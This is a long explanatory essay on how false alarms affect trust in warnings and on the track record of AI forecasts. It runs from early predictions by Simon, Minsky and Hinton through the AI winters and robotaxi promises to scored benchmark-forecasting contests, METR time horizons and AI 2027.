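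Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for storm strength and other influences on the death toll. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the local share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe who took shelter, so they had to infer from the casualty figures that people ignored the warnings.

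Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. Respondents in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have sheltered, but they did not think false alarms were more common. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings in most areas were false. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or those counties may differ in some way the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged caution, and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect.

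A larger study supports the sceptics. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because an average of almost 90% of warnings in respondents' counties were false, and for about 30% of respondents every one was. If people mostly stop responding before false alarms become that common, the survey could not have detected the effect.

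An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid that followed this rule gave the best possible advice, yet 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. When the aid recommended salting more often and 68% of those recommendations were false alarms, students trusted it less, followed it less and lost more money, though the effect was moderate, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

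In an experiment that gave students advice about freezing weather, cutting false alarms slightly below 64% made no significant difference, and cutting them a lot led to worse decisions. This complicates a proposal in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, where Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated that forecasters should adjust how readily they warn if false alarms make people less willing to comply. Telling the students the probability of freezing along with the advice helped more.

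Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangers. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 a smaller share of US tornado warnings have been false, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice. Missed disasters damage trust as well. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts an evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in 1976 with the failure to warn people before Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985. Experts later judged the evacuation justified, although no major eruption followed. The Nevado del Ruiz eruption killed about 23,000 people, and the failure to warn them has been criticized for decades.

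People can also tire of warnings about a danger that is plainly real. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from millions of phones to study responses to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but the response weakened as the war went on. The researchers estimate that the initial response prevented up to 45% of casualties in the early months.

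Most of these studies concern dangers that arrive within hours, so people learn whether a warning was false much sooner than they could for a forecast about 2050. For slow-building risks, a cry-wolf effect would require one forecaster's false alarms to make people distrust other forecasters, as when critics cite Ehrlich against climate scientists or old predictions about thinking machines against AI researchers. The tornado data can't show how strong that effect is.

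The finding about probabilities may carry over better. Ehrlich said flatly that hundreds of millions would starve. If he had put the chance at 20%, the good harvests of the 1970s would have done his reputation much less damage.

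## What did earlier waves of AI optimism predict, and what happened?

People who distrust forecasts about AI can point to many failures, some of them by the field's founders. These forecasts were either *late*, meaning that what they described happened after the predicted date, or *false*, meaning that it never happened or something quite different did. Both kinds mislead anyone who plans around the date, but a late forecast is still right about what will happen.

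### The founders' forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people make decisions, told a conference that machines could already think, learn and create. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. The table scores them, using the text in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

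| Forecast for 1967 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled a 1930s question in algebra in 1996, but AI did not prove first-rank results until the 2020s | At least 29 years late |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | By the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for real Bach | Late, but too vague to date |
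| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Some do, but most still don't | False |

The two men had some grounds for optimism, since their own program had proved theorems in logic and another played a fair game of checkers. But Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The methods also did not scale to harder problems, because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively.

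Computers took 40 years to master chess instead of the predicted ten. Many early researchers wrongly thought that a machine able to master the game would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue won by checking around 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

### Was the early hype as bad as its reputation?

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but was narrower than people remember.

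Critics most often quote Simon's claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The claim is usually dated to a 1965 book, but Simon first wrote it in 1960. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground. That softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage is about which jobs are worth giving to machines, and people can keep one even if machines can do every job. Simon was still forecasting that machines would be able to do any work by the 1980s. They could not, and whether they ever will is still an open question.

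The case of Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports Muehlhauser better. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also made other errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's documented forecast is from 1967, when he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, this forecast was also wrong, but by less than the one in *Life*.

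The clearest example of a forecast slipping comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years after his earlier date.

Other experts were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that existing methods would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and notes that AI researchers barely answered him.

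In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, said more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so the first two groups, more than half of the respondents, had expected it too soon.

Muehlhauser guesses that after 40 hours of study in the 1960s he would probably have sided with the sceptics. Nobody can test that guess, and he concedes that he cannot set aside his knowledge of what happened. His employer also had a reason to welcome a history that found less hype, since a record of wild hype makes current warnings about AI easier to dismiss. But he quotes the original texts at length, so readers can check his judgement against them.

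### The first AI winter

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating a few dozen Russian sentences, and one of the project's leaders suggested that useful translation could be three to five years away. The US government spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 its advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The government then cancelled its funding. Automatic translation did become an everyday tool, but nearly half a century later than forecast.

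The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's science funding council in 1973. He found that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities that had caused the early programs to fail. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with a clear military purpose, and the agency cut its spending on basic AI research.

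ALPAC and Lighthill judged the near future more accurately than the researchers had. The cuts still did harm, because sponsors also abandoned work that later succeeded. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, are the basis of today's AI. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple versions could not do certain tasks, and funding for the whole approach fell to almost nothing.

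Historians disagree about how hard this winter was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

### Expert systems and the second winter

Those applications were *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if–then rules drawn from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, R1, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1986, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

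Muehlhauser argues that the expert systems boom was mostly about selling narrow tools, and that few experts of the time were forecasting human-level AI. He found only three forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating from computing power rather than expert systems.

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason, translate and converse in ordinary language. The project spent roughly $400 million and produced fast parallel machines for logical reasoning, but in 1992 they still could not hold a conversation, and industry had little use for them. Computers that converse and translate well arrived about 30 years after the target date. They came from learning on huge amounts of text, not from the logical rules the Japanese planners had relied on.

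AI researchers wrote most of their programs in a language called Lisp, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as fast, and the market for the special machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. Companies were also finding expert systems costly to maintain, because the systems could not learn and staff had to write new rules whenever the business changed. DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s. The journalist H. P. Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993.

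Some AI researchers foresaw the downturn. At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that expectations were probably too high and could end in disaster, a danger he called an "AI winter". His warning came three years before the downturn, while money was still pouring into the field, and it made little difference.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

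Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. One is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, which they called weak evidence for the joke.

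Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

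Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by who they were:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Forecasters who had committed themselves to AGI, or to writing about the future, were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a forecast of 10 to 25 years, though the number of people in each group was small.

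Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of dates to the rest. This is weaker evidence against the rest than it seems, because the failed group includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, which leaves out nearly all the long-range ones.

The whole collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions in an edited version to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast date for human-level AI has moved closer since about 2020. If forecasts always put it 20 years away, that date would keep receding.

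### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that *deep learning*, which trains large neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. According to the magazine Inside Story, he added that "It might be ten years", which many accounts leave out. His forecast was therefore for 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

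*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist who says the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% since then. Hospitals are short of radiologists, whose average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

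AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the workforce grew (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). But Hinton said that AI would do the work better than people, which could happen without AI replacing them. He has since explained that he meant only image analysis.

He was partly right on that narrower reading. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a 2017 model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that later models beat doctors on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. But most of these models look for one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital.

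General-purpose models avoid the first limitation. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested several of them on difficult cases. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 83% for qualified radiologists. Hinton's five-year date was wrong even for image analysis, at least on hard cases. His ten-year date is harder to judge, because GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026.

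Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been wrong even if AI had come to read every scan better than a doctor. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover software that works alone. Demand also rises when scans become quicker. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

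The history of radiology was another reason for doubt. In 1998 US regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after it had helped doctors in trials. By 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be much worse now, because a radiologist needs five or six years of specialist training.

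### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies made many dated forecasts between 2015 and 2020, often while they were seeking investors or customers.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began robotaxi rides in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of robotaxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford shut down its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
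| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides by 2021 | They provided almost none |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022, and GM gave up in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | A fleet able to serve a million trips a day in the early 2020s | More than 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

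Robotaxis arrived later than forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. It provided 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 by 2026, across some ten US cities, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Ford's and GM's forecasts about their own businesses were wrong, since both companies gave up on robotaxis.

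The dates slipped because, although most driving is routine, a car with nobody at the wheel must also handle rare situations, and engineers can't list them all in advance. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars still depend on remote staff when they get stuck.

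The companies' promise that driverless cars would be safer has held up better than their predictions of when the cars would arrive. By Waymo's own calculation, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions that the software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be of little use in judging today's cars.

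Forecasters in this period were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too cautious. A 2016 survey asked AI experts when machines would reach particular milestones. Levermore (2023) checked the answers and judged that AI had progressed more slowly than the experts expected in robotics and game playing, but faster in writing text and code.

### The hype cycle

Robotaxis went through a burst of excitement, a slump in which several companies quit, and then steady growth. That sequence looks like the *hype cycle*, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. A new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises slowly to a plateau where people use it productively. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve and estimate how many years it needs to reach the plateau, so every chart contains dated forecasts.

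Few technologies follow the curve of Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the whole curve roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart each. Mullany relied on Gartner's placements, so some of the irregularity may come from analysts changing their minds.

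*The Economist* estimated separately in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through excitement and disappointment and then reach wide use, while many others spread without a slump. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered. The curve seems familiar partly because people remember the technologies that did recover.

AI as a whole fits the curve poorly, because it had two booms and two slumps before 2000. Neural networks lost their funding after 1969, came back in the 1980s, fell out of favour again in the 1990s and took over the field in the 2010s. An investor in 1995 could have placed them in the trough, but the curve would not have shown whether or when they would recover.

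## How accurate have AI forecasts been since 2020?

Herbert Simon and Geoffrey Hinton made their predictions in speeches and articles, with targets vague enough that people still argue about whether they came true. In the 2020s researchers began collecting AI forecasts with probabilities, dates and agreed rules for judging outcomes, so that anyone could score them. The record covers only about five years. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, whereas the field's founders had expected too much. Forecasters have more often expected people and governments to respond sooner than they did.

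### Early surprises on benchmarks

Many of these forecasts concern *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June until 2025. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The best score by then was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

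The forecasters missed the MATH score by 37.6 points, and someone who assumed no progress at all would have missed by 43.4, so their skill score was only 0.13. They were slightly unlucky, because Google's Minerva model set the record on the day the forecasts came due. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave roughly a 25% chance that the score would pass 50% by then, and it did so four years early.

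The contest also covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters expected a top score of 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, both made predictions in July 2022. In June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the ranges that Steinhardt and Metaculus had expected. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, AI experts second, superforecasters third and Hypermind last. *Superforecasters* are people with a proven record of accurate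 forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts.

Metaculus did less well on a broader set of questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 of them in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had settled by June 2023. The forecasts as a whole leaned towards neither fast nor slow progress, but only because users' underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They scored only a little better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. Prieto doubted that all the overestimated quantities had much to do with AI. One of them tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

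### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics. The organisers also asked short-range questions, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled by September 2025, when the institute scored them.

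Participants had forecast four measures of AI progress. One was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
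|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closely linked, because better language models raised every score, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Even with the link, a superforecaster who gave the gold medal 2.3% could not have given all four outcomes more than that without contradiction.

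The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The result therefore doesn't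 show that extending a trend is a better way to forecast AI than asking an AI expert, and assuming no change would have been wrong on all four AI outcomes.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to compare, because 60% on one test may be more impressive than 90% on another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers collect software tasks, work out how long each would take a skilled person, and record how often a model completes it. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an engineer five hours, although the model itself may finish them much faster. METR also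 publishes a shorter horizon based on 80% success.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra gave it a 20% chance of being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of being above about 40. In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast was much too low, and made a new guess of more than 100 hours.

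The 12-hour figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because only 19 of METR's tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Whether 24 or 100 hours proves closer will depend partly on which tasks METR uses by then. METR (2026) also warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. All of its tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require collaboration.

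The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about the 80% horizon. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, as well as from 60 superforecasters and members of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

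According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed. Superforecasters no longer lagged behind the experts on this measure, as they expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

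### What forecasters expected of 2025

The closest forecasts came from a group that expected AI to advance quickly. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 people who responded were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

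The table uses results from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which some forecasters may not have taken into account. The last column shows the skill score of the median forecast relative to a forecast of "no change".

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks, where 1 matches human experts | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
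| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

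The median benchmark forecast was close, except on Cybench. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The low skill score on SWE-bench Verified makes the forecast look worse than it was, because AI was already near the top of the scale and a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close.

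Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give someone with only basic training real help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Forecasters also gave a 40% chance of a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so nobody can score that forecast.

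The AI Digest group forecast FrontierMath scores more accurately than the experts who forecast them later. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

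Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread low scores. Suppose scores double every six months and have just risen from 2% to 4%. Extending the two-point gain gives 10% eighteen months later, while extending the doubling gives 32%. The doubling has to stop as scores near 100%, so extending it is only safe while they are low.

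In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo workers by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Most forecasters were least accurate on mathematical research. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert gave 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030.

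The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions in large surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054.

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved within 88 hours that they can. The proof came about 28 years before the median date in the survey. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. He had wrongly expected a larger gap between hard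 problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

The LEAP forecasts are harder to score than this suggests, because the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of these rules. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

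LEAP also requires a panel of five mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. That could be contentious because Tristan Buckmaster, one of two mathematicians who had solved crucial parts of the problem, accused OpenAI of muscling in on their work, which OpenAI denies. If recognition comes after 2030, the official answer for that year will be no, and people who gave a low probability will score well even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

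Survey answers about distant dates also depend heavily on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave an even chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about machines being able to fully take over every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the answers are 69 years apart, so officials can't safely treat either date as the field's considered view.

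### *AI 2027* and company leaders

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI learns to do all the coding at a leading company and then far surpasses people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, compared its numerical predictions with actual progress in 2025 and calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed 12 months away takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

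The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the pace was 75% by the mean and 84% by the median, both higher than the figure they led with. The result for the time horizon also depends on the comparison. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 AI was speeding up AI research only about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

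By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*. Todd agrees with that range and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He notes that it described the path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree about when an AI will be so good at coding that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than the AI. Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, and Lifland's is January 2030.

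Todd found that company leaders were mostly the only group who overestimated AI progress, and only by a little. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2025 that AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem in a year and a half. OpenAI solved one about 20 months later. Mayland had treated the remark as the most important evidence for his own forecast, after wondering whether Hassabis was serious.

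Other leaders did worse. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, the website that marked Hinton's forecast as missed, also marks three predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human. Musk's forecast does not fit Todd's rule well. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but Cotra judged in August 2026 that it was still far from organising a wedding by itself.

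AI company leaders know about unreleased models, and they also benefit when investors and customers are enthusiastic. Todd's rule corrects for that incentive, and it fits the past 18 months. But anyone who had applied it to Ford's or Tesla's promises about driverless cars would still have expected the cars years too early.

### Revenue, everyday use and politics

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue even when they got the benchmarks right. The AI Digest group forecast $16 billion for 2025, about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that correcting this would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. That would still have been too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. The LEAP panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and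 Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

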